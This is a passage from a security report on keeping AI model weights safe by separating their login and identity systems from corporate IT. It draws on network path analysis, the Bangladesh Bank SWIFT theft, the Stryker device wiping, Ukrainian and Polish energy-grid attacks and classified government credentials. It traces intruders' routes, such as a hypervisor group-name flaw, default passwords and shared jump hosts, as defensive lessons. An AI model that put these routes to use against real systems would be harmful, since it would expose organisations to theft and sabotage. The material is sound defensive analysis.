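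The company can't remove this path without stopping research. But it can require reviewers to approve each change with credentials from the weight environment, and then build the program there from the approved source. An intruder in the corporate system would then have to get malicious code past a reviewer, which is harder than pushing it through directly but still possible.

### Evidence from large networks

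*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) studied how far an intruder could spread through a large organization's network, using 8.5 days of records from March 2007 that covered 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts. Its graph of what controls what had about 4.5 million arrows of four types: a machine controls the accounts logged in to it, an account controls the groups it belongs to, and accounts and groups each control the machines they administer.

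The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random from those that people had logged in to. From 981 of them, an intruder could compromise more than 1,000 others. They call this an "identity snowball attack", because each new machine may hold the credentials of people with rights on still more machines. Even if credentials disappeared from a machine immediately after each login, an intruder starting from a typical machine could reach over 700 others within a day.

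Heat-ray, their software, looked for a small set of arrows whose removal would split the graph into large separate pieces. It proposed changes, learned from the ones the administrator rejected and tried again. Dunagan and colleagues compared it with simpler rules:

| Changes made to the graph | Starting machines, out of 1,000, that still led to over 1,000 others |
| --- | --- |
| None | 981 |
| Limit the most exposed powerful accounts to one machine each | Over 770 |
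| Remove administrator rights from 167 powerful groups | Over 500 |
| Both of these rules | Over 240 |
| One round of Heat-ray | 453 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |

The ten rounds took less than three hours and produced 1,745 acceptable changes. Heat-ray removed administrator rights from 160 groups, slightly fewer than the simple rule did, but it also made other changes and chose them for their effect on the whole graph. A company that removes only the most alarming-looking permissions may therefore leave the important paths open. These figures describe paths in one organization's graph, not actual attacks, but they are a reason to doubt that a large network has few such paths.

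A company protecting weights has to be stricter than Heat-ray. Dunagan and colleagues wanted to limit the spread of attacks across the organization, and they doubted that every dangerous starting point could be eliminated, because powerful administrators have to log in somewhere. The company can require administrators with power over the weights to log in only on machines inside the weight environment.

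The earlier calculation used *c* for the fraction of corporate takeovers that spread to the weights. Suppose five shared tools connect the two sides, and each gives an intruder an independent 10 percent chance of getting across. Then *c* is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Removing four of the tools lowers it to 10 percent, which is a large improvement against criminals. But a company aiming for SL4 should assume that the intruder will find and use any path that exists, so *c* stays at 1 until the company removes the last shared tool.

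Bouillot and Gras gave an example of how obscure the paths can be. A group with no obvious importance could edit a policy that applied to certain servers. Those servers were members of a second group, which could change the permissions of the directory's most powerful administrators. Members of the first group could therefore take over the directory in five steps.

In another example, the company's mail servers belonged to a group that could change the permissions of the domain administrators. An intruder who took over a mail server could therefore control the directory, though few people would think of a mail server as part of the identity system.

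### The ESXi domain-group flaw

In 2024, criminals exploited a flaw in ESXi, a widely used hypervisor from VMware. Microsoft's *Ransomware operators exploit ESXi hypervisor vulnerability for mass encryption* (2024) explains that an ESXi server joined to an Active Directory domain gave full control to every member of a group with a particular name. ESXi checked only the group's name and not its unique identifier, so anyone who could create a group in the directory could take control of the hypervisors. Because the group did not exist by default, a list of existing permissions might not have included this path.

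At an engineering firm in North America, the attackers stole the credentials of two domain administrators, then created the group. They encrypted the hypervisors' file system, which disabled the virtual machines. They also tried to encrypt machines outside the hypervisors, but Microsoft's security agent stopped them where the firm had installed it. The agent was a useful defense, but sharing its console with a weight environment would be dangerous.

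VMware fixed the flaw only in newer versions. It offered a workaround for ESXi 7.0, according to *Ransomware operators actively exploiting VMware ESXi hypervisor vulnerability*, a notice from IMDA, Singapore's media and communications regulator.

Even without this flaw, corporate directory administrators can add themselves to whichever group legitimately manages the hypervisors. If the weight environment's login server runs on one of those hypervisors, these administrators control that server too.

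### The wiping of Stryker's devices

Stryker, an American medical equipment maker, suffered a more visible attack on March 11, 2026. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that day, citing an unnamed source, that the attackers appeared to have used Microsoft Intune, a device management service, to erase the company's devices remotely. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, also names Intune and reports that thousands of devices were erased, while *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) reports tens of thousands. Handala, a group with Iranian backing, claimed responsibility.

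The reports that the attackers used no malware came from Stryker's first statements, which the company later corrected. On March 23, Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) reported that the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity. The file could not spread by itself.

Device management services normally include remote wiping, which is meant for lost or stolen laptops. If researchers' dedicated laptops are enrolled in the corporate service, an intruder could use it to install programs on the laptops, or to erase them and stop the researchers' work.

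The attack disrupted Stryker's ordering, manufacturing and shipping, and some hospitals had to reschedule operations that needed custom implants. But several of Stryker's digital products kept working. They ran on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Stryker said the connections used to maintain one of them, Vocera Edge, were also isolated from the affected systems. This is good evidence that separate infrastructure with separate maintenance can survive a serious corporate breach.

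The survival of some Stryker products is weaker evidence for separate identity systems. One of them, Vocera Ease, used Microsoft's Entra ID for logins, and Stryker did not disclose whether that product shared a tenant with the rest of the company. The attackers may also never have tried to reach the surviving products.

A week after the attack, CISA (2026) urged organizations to harden their device management systems. WaterISAC's *CISA Urges Endpoint Management System Hardening Following Stryker Incident*, a summary for water utilities, lists limited administrator rights, phishing-resistant logins and a second administrator's approval for sensitive actions. As with approvals for weight access, requiring a second administrator adds little protection if the attacker controls the identity provider that authenticates both administrators.

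### How companies analyze paths today

ANSSI's current method starts with a trusted core of the few systems that manage everything else, such as the directory's own servers. Analysts then look for control paths, where one system legitimately manages another, and attack paths, where a weakness would probably let someone who has compromised one system take over another. They add every system with such a link to the core and repeat the search from there. The core shrinks again as they remove permissions and fix flaws.

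Software can do much of this work. ANSSI names BloodHound and PingCastle for Active Directory, and its own tool OSAKA for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many servers. In *AD Miner* (2024), Vannier, Besnard and Boisset call BloodHound excellent but designed mostly for attackers, and PingCastle good for defenders but with almost no graphs. They add that ANSSI has archived the tool that came out of Bouillot and Gras's work.

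The results can miss routes that the data doesn't cover. Heat-ray's four types of arrows left out software flaws, backup programs and help desks. Its records covered little more than a week, so a powerful account that logged in once a month could easily have been missed. A compromised machine could also give false information about who had administrator rights on it. Bouillot and Gras had not yet modeled trust between forests, which is one of the first things a company with two directories would want to check.

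Path analysis can also overstate the danger. A firewall may block a connection that the permissions allow, and Bouillot and Gras warn that complicated inheritance rules can produce false paths. In an environment that holds model weights, investigating a false path is probably safer than assuming that the firewall will block the connection.

The analysis tool can itself become a shared tool. If one scanner has administrator rights in both systems, whoever controls the scanner controls both. Bouillot and Gras found that an ordinary account could collect most of the information they needed from the directory. Each team could therefore scan its own side with limited rights and combine the results on a computer with no network connection. The finished graph is valuable to an attacker, so the company should protect it as carefully as the weight environment's own settings.

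### Testing separation by assuming a total corporate compromise

Graph analysis finds the paths that someone thought to record. To look for others, a company can hire testers and give them everything on the corporate side from the start:

1. The weight team builds a copy of the weight environment with the same tools and settings but worthless weights.
2. The company gives the testers control of the corporate directory, signing keys, help desk, management tools and code repository, or of realistic copies.
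3. The testers try to read a marked file in the weight storage, add a user or run a program on a weight machine.
4. The weight team removes each route they find, and the testers start again.

This test starts inside the corporate network, which an ordinary security test may spend most of its time trying to enter. It can therefore find a weak boundary around the weights even when corporate defenses are strong. The copy has to match the real environment closely, including the small exceptions administrators have made over the years, because these often create paths across that boundary.

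The company can also disconnect the weight environment from all corporate systems for a day and see what stops working. If researchers can't log in, or a server can't fetch a key, the weight environment depends on something outside it. Some dependencies are harmless, such as a feed that only updates a status page. The test also misses tools that can take control of the environment but aren't needed every day, such as a deployment agent with no updates to install.

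For each tool that remains, the weight team can ask what a hostile administrator of that tool could do. This analysis covers attacks too slow for a test of a few weeks, such as building a reviewer's trust over many months before submitting malicious code. It also covers people who have accounts on both sides.

A test that finds a route between the systems proves that they aren't separate. Finding no route is much weaker evidence that they are, because no company will hire testers on the scale of the attackers that the draft SL5 standard is designed to defend against.

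Microsoft recommends an annual security assessment of Active Directory, while ANSSI advises repeating the path analysis whenever the trusted core changes. ANSSI's advice suits a weight environment better, because a new backup contract or a replacement batch of laptops can restore a path that the company removed the year before.

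## What banks learned from the SWIFT secure zone

Banks also have to protect a few very sensitive computers from the rest of their own networks. These computers connect them to SWIFT, a member-owned messaging network that many banks use to send international payment orders. In February 2016, thieves used those computers at Bangladesh Bank, the central bank of Bangladesh, to send payment orders in its name. SWIFT then introduced security rules for its users that limit how far a bank can rely on its ordinary login system for payments.

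### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In a 2018 affidavit published by the US Department of Justice, an FBI agent attributes the theft to North Korean hackers and traces their route:

1. In October 2014, the hackers began researching banks in Bangladesh online.
2. On January 29, 2015, they emailed 16 addresses at Bangladesh Bank, posing as a job applicant with a link to a résumé. Within a month, at least three of the bank's computers had tried to download the linked file.
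3. By March 2015, they had moved to other parts of the network and installed a backdoor, a program that let them keep returning. It disguised its traffic as ordinary encrypted traffic.
4. In May 2015, someone opened accounts in the Philippines under false names to receive the money.
5. On January 29, 2016, a year after the first emails, the hackers moved to SWIFTLIVE, the core of the bank's Swift operations. They tried at least four times to log in. One attempt used the name of a South American currency exchange that they were also targeting, probably by mistake.
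6. They then impersonated employees who were authorized to send payments. In early February, they ordered the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out money from Bangladesh Bank's dollar account.
7. Their malware interfered with the printed confirmations and the database that recorded each message, presumably so that staff wouldn't notice.

The hackers sent 35 orders for about $951 million. The New York Fed blocked 30 of them, worth about $850 million, and carried out the other five. A bank in Sri Lanka stopped one payment of $20 million, but $81 million reached the Philippines, where the thieves laundered it partly through casinos. By 2025, Bangladesh had recovered only about $15 million.

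The payment orders were authentic Swift messages from Bangladesh Bank's own system, so the New York Fed couldn't have detected the fraud by checking who sent them. Similarly, an environment that holds model weights can't detect a forged token by checking its signature if the signature is valid.

The theft was easier because the bank had not separated its payment system from the rest of its network, or from the records staff would have used to spot the fraud. Hackers who got in through employees' email could reach the payment system and then tamper with those records. The login attempt under the currency exchange's name should have been a warning, because the bank had no account with that name and few people have any reason to log in to such a system.

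The evidence about identity systems is less direct. The hackers could act as payment operators, but the affidavit's account of their route doesn't show whether SWIFTLIVE took its accounts from the bank's general directory. If it did, anyone who controlled that directory could have created or reset an operator's login. Otherwise, the hackers must have obtained the operators' logins some other way, and a separate directory alone would not have stopped them.

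### Swift's Customer Security Programme

After the theft, Swift set up the Customer Security Programme, which sets rules for how users protect their own systems. According to Swift's *Understand Controls*, Swift publishes a new edition of the rules each July, and it takes effect a year later. Controls are either mandatory or advisory, and advisory controls are recommendations that may later become mandatory. New controls start as advisory to give users time to plan and pay for them.

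The 2026 edition of Swift's Customer Security Controls Framework has 26 mandatory and 6 advisory controls, according to Deloitte, and which ones apply depends on how a user connects to Swift. Between July 1 and December 31, every user must submit an attestation, a formal statement of which mandatory controls it meets.

An independent assessment has to support the attestation. Resnik (2026) explains in *Preparing Swift CSCF v2026 Assessment* that the assessor can be an outside firm or a sufficiently independent team within the bank, such as internal audit. Resnik, who writes for a security company that does these assessments, lists screenshots, firewall rules and live demonstrations as possible evidence. For some controls, showing the relevant policy setting in Active Directory is enough. Such evidence can confirm that a setting exists but would probably miss a hidden control path like the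 backup server in the previous section.

Swift doesn't expel a bank for failing the controls. *Swift Customer Security Programme v2026*, by the assessment firm BDO, explains that a bank's counterparties (the other institutions it deals with) can see in a shared directory that it doesn't comply. Swift also informs the bank's financial supervisor. A bank that submits no attestation breaches its contract with Swift, and a new user has to attest before joining the network.

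According to BDO, Swift has added no AI-specific controls in response to attacks that use frontier AI, but expects users to apply the existing ones more urgently and consistently. Swift's own plan includes operating as if a breach has already happened.

### Inside the secure zone

The main control requires a bank to keep its Swift computers in a "secure zone", separate from the general office network. A nearly identical control covers customer connectors, the systems some users run to exchange payment data with Swift or with a company that connects them to it.

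Only users with a login can read Swift's full framework, but the Russian compliance site Securitm reproduces guidance from the 2022 edition. Later editions may differ in detail but have the same aim. The 2025 control still calls for a "separated secure zone" to protect Swift systems from compromises of the wider enterprise, according to Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) SWIFT Customer Security Controls Framework 2025* (2026). The 2026 edition keeps the principle of protecting critical systems from what Swift's course list calls the "General IT Environment".

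In the 2022 guidance, the zone contains the software that creates and sends Swift messages, the hardware security module and any computers used only to operate or administer these systems. Employees' ordinary computers stay outside, and an operator who works from one usually has to go through a jump server, a hardened machine that is the only way in. The jump server has no unnecessary software, restricts risky activities such as email and keeps logs. Administrators either use a separate jump server with multifactor authentication or get temporary access that someone approves and the system records.

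The rules close many routes into the zone, but some remain:

| Boundary | Rule in the 2022 guidance | Route that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | Firewalls allow only listed connections, and the bank reviews the rules at least once a year | Payment data from back-office systems outside the zone |
| Firewall administration | Administrators don't log in through the enterprise authentication system | The separate login service they use instead |
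| Operators' computers | A dedicated computer inside the zone, or an ordinary one with restricted access | Malware on an ordinary computer can act during a session |
| Passwords | As far as possible, nobody stores or uses the zone's passwords outside it | Encrypted backups, which are exempt |
| Shared scanning tools | The bank should monitor where the tools' credentials are used | Whoever controls the scanner may be able to use those credentials |

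The rule on firewall administrators matters because a firewall around the zone gives little protection if an intruder in the corporate directory can log in to the firewall and change its rules.

Allowing ordinary office computers conflicts with Microsoft's clean source principle, so it is harder to justify for model weights. The same guidance offers an alternative, a computer used only inside the zone, which is closer to the dedicated laptops described in earlier sections.

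The 2026 edition applies more of the rules to customer connectors. According to usd, a German security company, the newly mandatory controls for these connectors include restricted internet access, multifactor authentication and tighter control of administrators' accounts.

The 2026 edition also requires banks to protect new connections between their Swift systems and the first back-office systems that exchange data with them. BDO expects the 2028 edition to extend the rule to older connections. Encryption makes it hard to alter a payment in transit, but an intruder who controls the back-office system can still create a fraudulent payment there. Similarly, an intruder who controls the system where researchers write their code could send malicious code into a weight environment over an encrypted connection.

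### When a bank can share its login service

The 2022 guidance, quoted in Securitm's *Overall design goals for implementing environment separation*, allows a login service outside the Swift zone to help control access to it under either of two conditions. The service must be "in another existing secure zone that has similar controls", or it must be "only used to filter the connections to the SWIFT infrastructure component". In the second case, "another authentication mechanism residing in the secure zone" must control access to the component itself.

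A directory that runs on the general office network doesn't meet the first condition. The second condition allows that directory to decide whose connection reaches the boundary, but requires a system inside the zone to check the person again and decide whether to let them in. An intruder who controls the office directory still has to defeat the second check. This arrangement, in which both systems must agree, had the lowest risk in the earlier calculation.

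The first condition allows several sensitive assets to share one identity system. A bank could run one well-protected login service for all its payment systems, as long as the service is in a zone with similar controls. An AI company could likewise use one protected identity system for its weights, its signing keys and the backups of both. An intruder who took over that system could reach all three, so the company would have to protect it as strongly as the most valuable of them requires.

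The guidance for customer connectors covers directories in more detail. Securitm's *Control Definition* lists "compromise of enterprise authentication system" first among the risks this control addresses. Securitm's *Access to the secure zone systems* gives the example of machines that are "not a member of the corporate directory service" but belong to the secure zone's own directory. The control was advisory in 2022, but Swift expected to make it mandatory in the next edition.

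Banks with mature security programs could consider keeping a shared login service if they protected it with a comprehensive set of other defenses, such as one-way trust, read-only access and close monitoring. The delegation flaw in Microsoft's red forest is a reason to be wary of one-way trust.

This exception is narrow, because a bank whose zone depends on an enterprise directory or another shared function has to make sure that any compromise of that function "will not compromise the security of the in-scope components". A bank that lets its office directory decide who can send payments could hardly meet that condition. The test of a total corporate compromise in the previous section would be a good way to check.

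Shared tools get more lenient treatment. *Testing SWIFT systems in a more secure world*, by WithSecure, a company that tests these systems, noted that the 2020 edition allowed a vulnerability scanner to serve both the zone and the wider enterprise. The bank was supposed to monitor the scanner's credentials, which may reveal misuse but doesn't remove the control path from the wider enterprise into the zone.

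### Whether the rules reduced theft

The affidavit links the hackers who broke into Bangladesh Bank to intrusions at banks in Vietnam, the Philippines, Africa and Southeast Asia. In some of the intrusions it covers, the banks noticed before any money left or later had the transfers reversed. By June 2016, authorities were investigating breaches at as many as 12 banks linked to Swift, according to Deichler (2016).

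Thefts continued after Swift started the program. In 2017, thieves tried to take about $60.1 million from Far Eastern International Bank in Taiwan, which lost about $160,000, and $4.4 million from NIC Asia Bank in Nepal, which lost about $580,000.

Swift says in *Reinforcing the security of the global banking system* that it chose the mandatory controls for "near-term, tangible security gains and risk reduction". It would be hard to demonstrate that the controls met this goal. A high attestation rate would show that users report on their controls, but not that the controls keep intruders out.

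Losses are also a poor measure of how well identity separation works. Suppose thieves make *n* serious attempts a year, successfully send payment orders in a fraction *t* of them, request an average of *m* dollars each time and keep a fraction *f* of the money. Yearly losses are roughly *n* × *t* × *m* × *f*. A separate login system mainly reduces *t*, which the other mandatory controls can also reduce.

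The fraction the thieves keep depends heavily on other institutions. It was about 8.5 percent at Bangladesh Bank, 13 percent at NIC Asia Bank and 0.3 percent at Far Eastern. If every order from Bangladesh Bank had gone through and nobody had stopped the money, the same identity failure would have led to a loss almost 12 times as large. Faster fraud checks at receiving banks can therefore cut losses even if intruders get into payment systems just as often.

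Attackers can also move to other targets, which reduces *n*. The FBI also attributed the 2025 Bybit theft to North Korea, which took about 18 times as much in cryptocurrency as was stolen from Bangladesh Bank. If fewer thieves now attack banks through Swift, part of the reason may be that they can steal more elsewhere.

A fairer test would compare break-ins at banks with and without separate login systems. But banks with them probably also patch faster and monitor more closely, so even that comparison could overstate the benefit of separation. The strongest evidence for separation is still the route the hackers took at Bangladesh Bank, from office email to the payment system.

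### Differences between payments and model weights

Both banks and AI companies have a small group of people who can do serious damage with a genuine login. But after a fraudulent payment, other institutions can help a bank keep the money from the thieves. Swift operates a process called Stop and Recall for payment cancellation messages, and a receiving bank can hold suspicious money before the thieves withdraw it. An AI company has no comparable institution to help it once someone has copied its weights.

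The closest equivalent to blocking a payment is a limit on outgoing data, which slows copying. A company that notices the copying halfway through and cuts the connection may leave the thief with an incomplete model that doesn't work. Once the copy is complete, *f* is effectively 1. A separate login is worth more to an AI company than to a bank facing the same chance of a break-in, because the AI company has fewer ways to limit the damage afterward.

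A secure zone is also easier to run for payments than for model weights. Payment operators repeat a small number of tasks, so the zone needs only a few kinds of connection, but AI researchers keep bringing in new programs and changing how they use the weights. An AI company that copied a bank's short list of allowed connections would have to either restrict research or keep approving exceptions.

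Swift can impose its rules because banks need its network. Banks also have reason to care whether their counterparties comply, since a bank that acts on a fraudulent order may end up in a costly dispute. No organization currently sets common identity rules for access to AI companies' weights and requires every developer to attest that it follows them. If one published such attestations, AI companies' customers might pay less attention to them than banks do, because much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on other people. Cloud companies that host the weights could require separate identity systems in their contracts, but they compete for AI companies' business.

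Swift has moved slowly despite its influence over banks. It gives users up to 18 months to prepare for a new requirement, and older back-office connections may remain outside the new rule until 2028, twelve years after the theft.

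## Separate domains in industrial control systems and how they were breached

For decades, power stations, refineries and factories have kept their most sensitive computers, which run turbines, open valves and trip circuit breakers, separate from their office networks. Engineers call these computers operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from office IT. An attack on OT can injure people, whereas one on an office network mostly results in lost data or working time.

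Control equipment is also hard to protect. It may stay in service for decades, and much of it accepts commands without checking who sent them. Plants often have to wait for a planned shutdown to install a security update. They therefore depend heavily on keeping intruders off the control network.

### What the guidance says about identity

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the FBI and three US government departments, tells plants not to connect their office and control identity systems directly. A plant that uses Active Directory for its control systems should keep that directory entirely separate from the office one, ideally as its own forest or domain, with no direct trust between the two. CISA is concerned that attackers who steal directory credentials from the office network can use shared domains or passwords to move into the control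 network.

This is stricter than CISA's general zero trust model, which encourages agencies to integrate their identity stores where appropriate. CISA evidently thinks direct integration is a bad idea for systems that can cause physical harm. An AI company could make a similar exception for its weights.

A company applying this advice to model weights should choose a separate forest, because a new domain inside the corporate forest would still be inside the same security boundary.

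NIST's advice is milder. In *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023) give the example of a plant with one authentication server for the office and another for the control network, but only as an option to consider. They also ask companies to weigh the risk of letting office accounts into the control network against the convenience of central accounts. NIST later contributed to firmer guidance from CISA.

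Both documents refer to IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial security. Stouffer and colleagues recommend dividing the network into levels or zones and allowing connections only between neighboring ones, and they apply the same idea to IEC 62443. A buffer zone lies between the office and control networks, and all traffic between them must pass through services in that zone.

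Under CISA's guidance, remote users connect through a jump host in the buffer zone, with multifactor authentication. Stouffer and colleagues add that the control side should start the connection and that plant staff should know about it and be able to unplug it quickly. They also recommend keeping maintenance laptops inside the control environment as far as possible, because a laptop connected to two networks at once can bridge them.

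Some plants use data diodes, devices that physically allow data to travel in only one direction. These usually let measurements out and block incoming commands. In an environment that holds model weights, the main concern is instead data leaving, since a thief needs to get the weights out. Even a one-way link that sends security logs to the corporate team could carry weights out if an intruder controlled the sending machine. The company would therefore have to limit how much data the link can carry.

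Separate directories also protect plants from mistakes by office administrators. Stouffer and colleagues warn that a directory can disrupt control systems by applying policies such as automatic logoff to them.

### An audit rule that encourages separation

A rule from NERC, North America's grid reliability body, gives electricity companies another reason to separate their directories. Waterfall Security's *NERC CIP Tricky Bits* explains that if the office directory manages computers at even one power plant or substation above the lowest risk category, the company has to review every account in that directory at least every 15 months. In Waterfall's example, that means 40,000 accounts, most of which belong to people with no access to the plant.

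At one minute per account, the review would take about 670 hours, compared with a little over three for a separate directory with 200 accounts. Waterfall's author knows of no North American utility that lets an office directory manage such computers, or lets those computers' own directory trust an office one. Waterfall Security sells equipment for separating networks, so it has an interest in this advice.

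These utilities may have separated their directories to shorten an audit, so their choice is weak evidence that separation prevents breaches. But the rule is a useful model for AI companies' customers or regulators, who could require regular reviews of every account in any directory that can grant access to weights. A company with 5,000 employees and 170 weight users would then have a good reason to give the weights their own directory, even if it weren't required to.

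### Ukraine's power grid in 2015

On December 23, 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing center, and SANS, a security training organization, reconstructed the attack from public information in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). The attackers used stolen user credentials to log in to the control systems remotely and shut off the power, according to Dark Reading's *Lessons From The Ukraine Electric Grid Hack*.

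The attackers operated the circuit breakers through the companies' existing remote access tools, which handled their commands as if they came from legitimate staff. The companies restored power within a few hours, but eWEEK reports that destructive programs had erased much of the data investigators needed.

A separate directory would have helped if the attackers stole office logins that also worked on the control systems, but not if they stole the control systems' own logins. Requiring a hardware key for remote access would have made either attack harder.

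### Poland's energy sites in 2025

On December 29, 2025, during snow and freezing weather, attackers tried to destroy equipment and data at energy sites across Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, a national incident response team, covers attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska later disclosed an attack on a smaller heat plant.

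At each wind or solar farm, a single device served as both the firewall and the gateway for remote staff. It was reachable from the internet and accepted logins without a second factor. Companies in the industry often use the same accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen login may have given the attackers access to many farms. The farms' networks were often divided into segments, but the same device controlled traffic between the segments, and the attackers had administrator rights on it.

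Much of the equipment behind the firewall still had its default password. The attackers disabled the controllers that connected the farms to the grid operators. The farms kept generating electricity, but the operators could no longer monitor or control them remotely.

At the large heat plant, the attackers also came in through remote access accounts with no second factor. The gateway had stored some users' logins for a jump host, so the attackers could open the jump host without another password. They then used it, though it was meant to control entry to other systems, to reach the servers that ran the plant's Active Directory.

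The attackers gained privileged accounts in the directory and used the directory to send a destructive program to the plant's computers. Security software detected the program and stopped it on more than 100 machines where it had already started running.

Someone had already copied the plant's entire directory database in July 2025, though CERT Polska could not confirm that the same group was responsible. The earlier intruder had also looked through files on machines whose names suggested industrial control. CERT Polska did not say whether the control systems had a separate directory.

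In the same campaign, the attackers tried to log in to cloud services with credentials taken from the victims' networks, and downloaded emails and files about control systems. An AI company should keep the plans for its weight environment out of ordinary email, because they could show an intruder where to look for a way in.

### A route through the grid operator's network

The smaller heat plant supplies about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces an attack there that went around the plant's main defenses:

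1. The attackers took over the firewall at a wind farm.
2. They moved to a cellular router that connected the farm to the grid operator's private mobile network.
3. On that network, they found an industrial controller belonging to the heat plant. It still had its default password.
4. The controller was also connected to the plant's control network, which they explored for a week.
5. On December 29, they stopped several of the plant's controllers, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system.

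Once inside, the attackers tried to log in to the plant's own firewall and failed, but they didn't need that access. The plant's staff restored the equipment quickly, and customers did not lose heat.

This route did not involve office accounts, so separating the office and control directories would not have blocked it. The grid operator had strict rules for how data passed between its systems and the farm's equipment, but none for the router's administration page. The operator's private network also let any connected device contact any other. CERT Polska found that this arrangement was common in Poland.

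CERT Polska advises companies to trust such a network no more than the internet if they can't check how it is set up. An environment that holds model weights could have similar connections, such as a server manufacturer's remote maintenance link or the controls for a data center's cooling. An AI company should include these connections when it maps the paths to its weights.

### Which bridges the attackers used

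| Case | Did the control systems have a separate directory? | Did the attackers reach the control systems? | Bridge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ukrainian electricity companies, 2015 | Unclear | Yes, and they cut off power | Remote access with stolen logins |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Devices used their own local accounts | Yes, but the farms kept generating | Remote access without a second factor, default passwords and possibly reused ones |
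| Large Polish heat plant, 2025 | Not stated | An intruder looked through files on what appear to be control machines | Remote access without a second factor, then a jump host with a stored login |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | The controller used as the way in had a local account | Yes, and they stopped a turbine | The grid operator's private network and a default password |

Every case involved remote access or an outside connection. None clearly shows an intruder taking over an office directory and then breaking into a separate control directory. The cases are therefore better evidence for securing remote access and changing default passwords than for or against separate directories.

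Some plants also protect against determined attackers with a physical key switch, which doesn't depend on accounts. CISA lists Trisis, also known as Triton, among the malware built to attack industrial systems. It targets the safety systems that shut down a plant before an accident. Stouffer and colleagues advise plants to leave the key switch on such equipment in the "Run" position unless someone is programming it. An intruder with a stolen login can't turn the key remotely. A weight environment could use a similar switch on the device that limits outgoing data, so that nobody can raise the limit without going to the data center.

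### Control systems with no directory

Microsoft says in its notice retiring the red forest that control networks with no outside connection typically don't run their own Active Directory. People log in with accounts stored on each device, and several operators may share an account.

Local accounts leave an intruder without a central system that can change everyone's permissions or send a program to every machine. The attackers used such a system at the large Polish plant. But local accounts are independent only if their passwords differ. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers could automate part of the damage because so many devices accepted a known default password.

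Removing someone's access also takes much longer. Suppose an engineer who knows the shared passwords for ten devices at each of 30 sites leaves the company. Someone then has to change 300 passwords. At ten minutes each, that is 50 hours of work before any travel, whereas an administrator can close a directory account in a minute. A company with several departures a year may put off the work, leaving former employees with passwords that still open its equipment.

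CISA suggests storing shared passwords in a vault that can also change them. This saves time, but the vault should be on the control side and should not accept office logins. After a breach, changing passwords may not be enough. At a Polish manufacturing company attacked on the same day as the energy sites, the intruders had set up the firewall to send them a privileged user's password every week.

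Plants have a good reason to tolerate some shared accounts, because an operator may have only seconds to prevent an accident and typing a password could take too long. A weight environment rarely has such emergencies, so it has much less reason to share accounts. With 170 users and many servers, a small directory of its own would probably be safer than hundreds of local accounts.

### Why successful separation is hard to see

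Published cases understate how often separation works, because companies rarely announce an attack that failed at the boundary. In an invented example, attackers target 100 plants with separate directories and 100 with shared directories, and get into the control systems of 10 and 40 respectively. Half of the successful attacks become public, but only 2 percent of the failed ones do. Among the published cases, about 74 percent of attacks on plants with separate directories would have succeeded, and about 94 percent of attacks on plants with shared ones, although the true rates are 10 and 40 percent.

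| | Separate directory | Shared directory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks that succeed | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Successful attacks that become public | 5 | 20 |
| Failed attacks that become public | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Apparent success rate in public cases | 74 percent | 94 percent |

In this example, separation prevents three-quarters of the breaches, yet someone who read only the public cases would think it barely helped.

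Successful attacks can go unnoticed too. The smaller Polish plant was undergoing maintenance, and its managers at first blamed a contractor's engineers for the shutdown and reported it only for information. CERT Polska investigated it as a possible attack because it knew about the other attacks that day, and then needed more than three months to work out what had happened. Without those other attacks, a similar failure might have been recorded as a contractor's mistake.

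Breach counts are also misleading unless we know how many plants use each design. If Waterfall is right about North American utilities, almost any future breach of their larger plants will involve a separate directory or no directory, however well separation works. Netresec's *OT Networks Still Need Monitoring*, a practitioner's response to the Polish follow-up report, observes that many control systems now have effective protection at their network boundary. Those systems seldom appear in incident reports.

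Comparisons within a single attack avoid some of these problems. At some of the Polish farms, the owners had changed the default administrator password on the computers that operators use to monitor equipment. The attackers tried to break into these computers and failed, but they damaged computers that still had the default password. The owners who changed the password may have been more careful in other ways, but both groups faced the same attackers in the same campaign. This is fairly good evidence that a credential the attackers don't already have can stop them, even after they control the firewall.

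## Classified government networks and their separate credentials

The US Department of Defense uses separate credentials on a far larger scale than a bank's secure zone does. It runs a separate network for each level of secrecy, and staff need a different credential for each network. A leak could seriously damage national security if the information is Secret, and cause exceptionally grave damage if it is Top Secret. An officer who handles both unclassified and Secret files has two smart cards, with certificates that trace back to different root certificate authorities.

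### Different cards and certificate roots

The Common Access Card (CAC) is the standard login card for the Department of Defense's unclassified networks. It doesn't work on SIPRNet, the main network for Secret information, which staff access with a separate card called a SIPRNet token. The current rules are in the department's *Public Key Infrastructure and Public Key Enabling* (2023).

The token's certificates belong to the National Security Systems public key infrastructure (PKI). The National Security Agency (NSA) runs the PKI's root certificate authority, according to the Committee on National Security Systems' *Instruction for National Security Systems Public Key Infrastructure X.509 Certificate Policy*.

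| Information | Credential | Who manages the certificates | Who can hold one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unclassified | Common Access Card | The Defense Department | Employees and contractors with network accounts |
| Secret | SIPRNet token | The NSA runs the root, and agencies can run issuing authorities under it | Employees and contractors with accounts on Secret networks, and some allied officers |
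| Top Secret intelligence | Certificate from the intelligence agencies' own PKI | The Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Eligible intelligence staff |

The department's most closely held projects, called special access programs, are outside its general rules, and their systems "must be managed independently".

Administrators need extra cards. On unclassified networks, a person who administers a whole domain must use one card for the domain administrator account and another for ordinary system administration. On Secret networks, administrators use a card that holds only a login certificate, so they can't sign or decrypt email with it. Someone who does all of this work on both networks could carry five cards.

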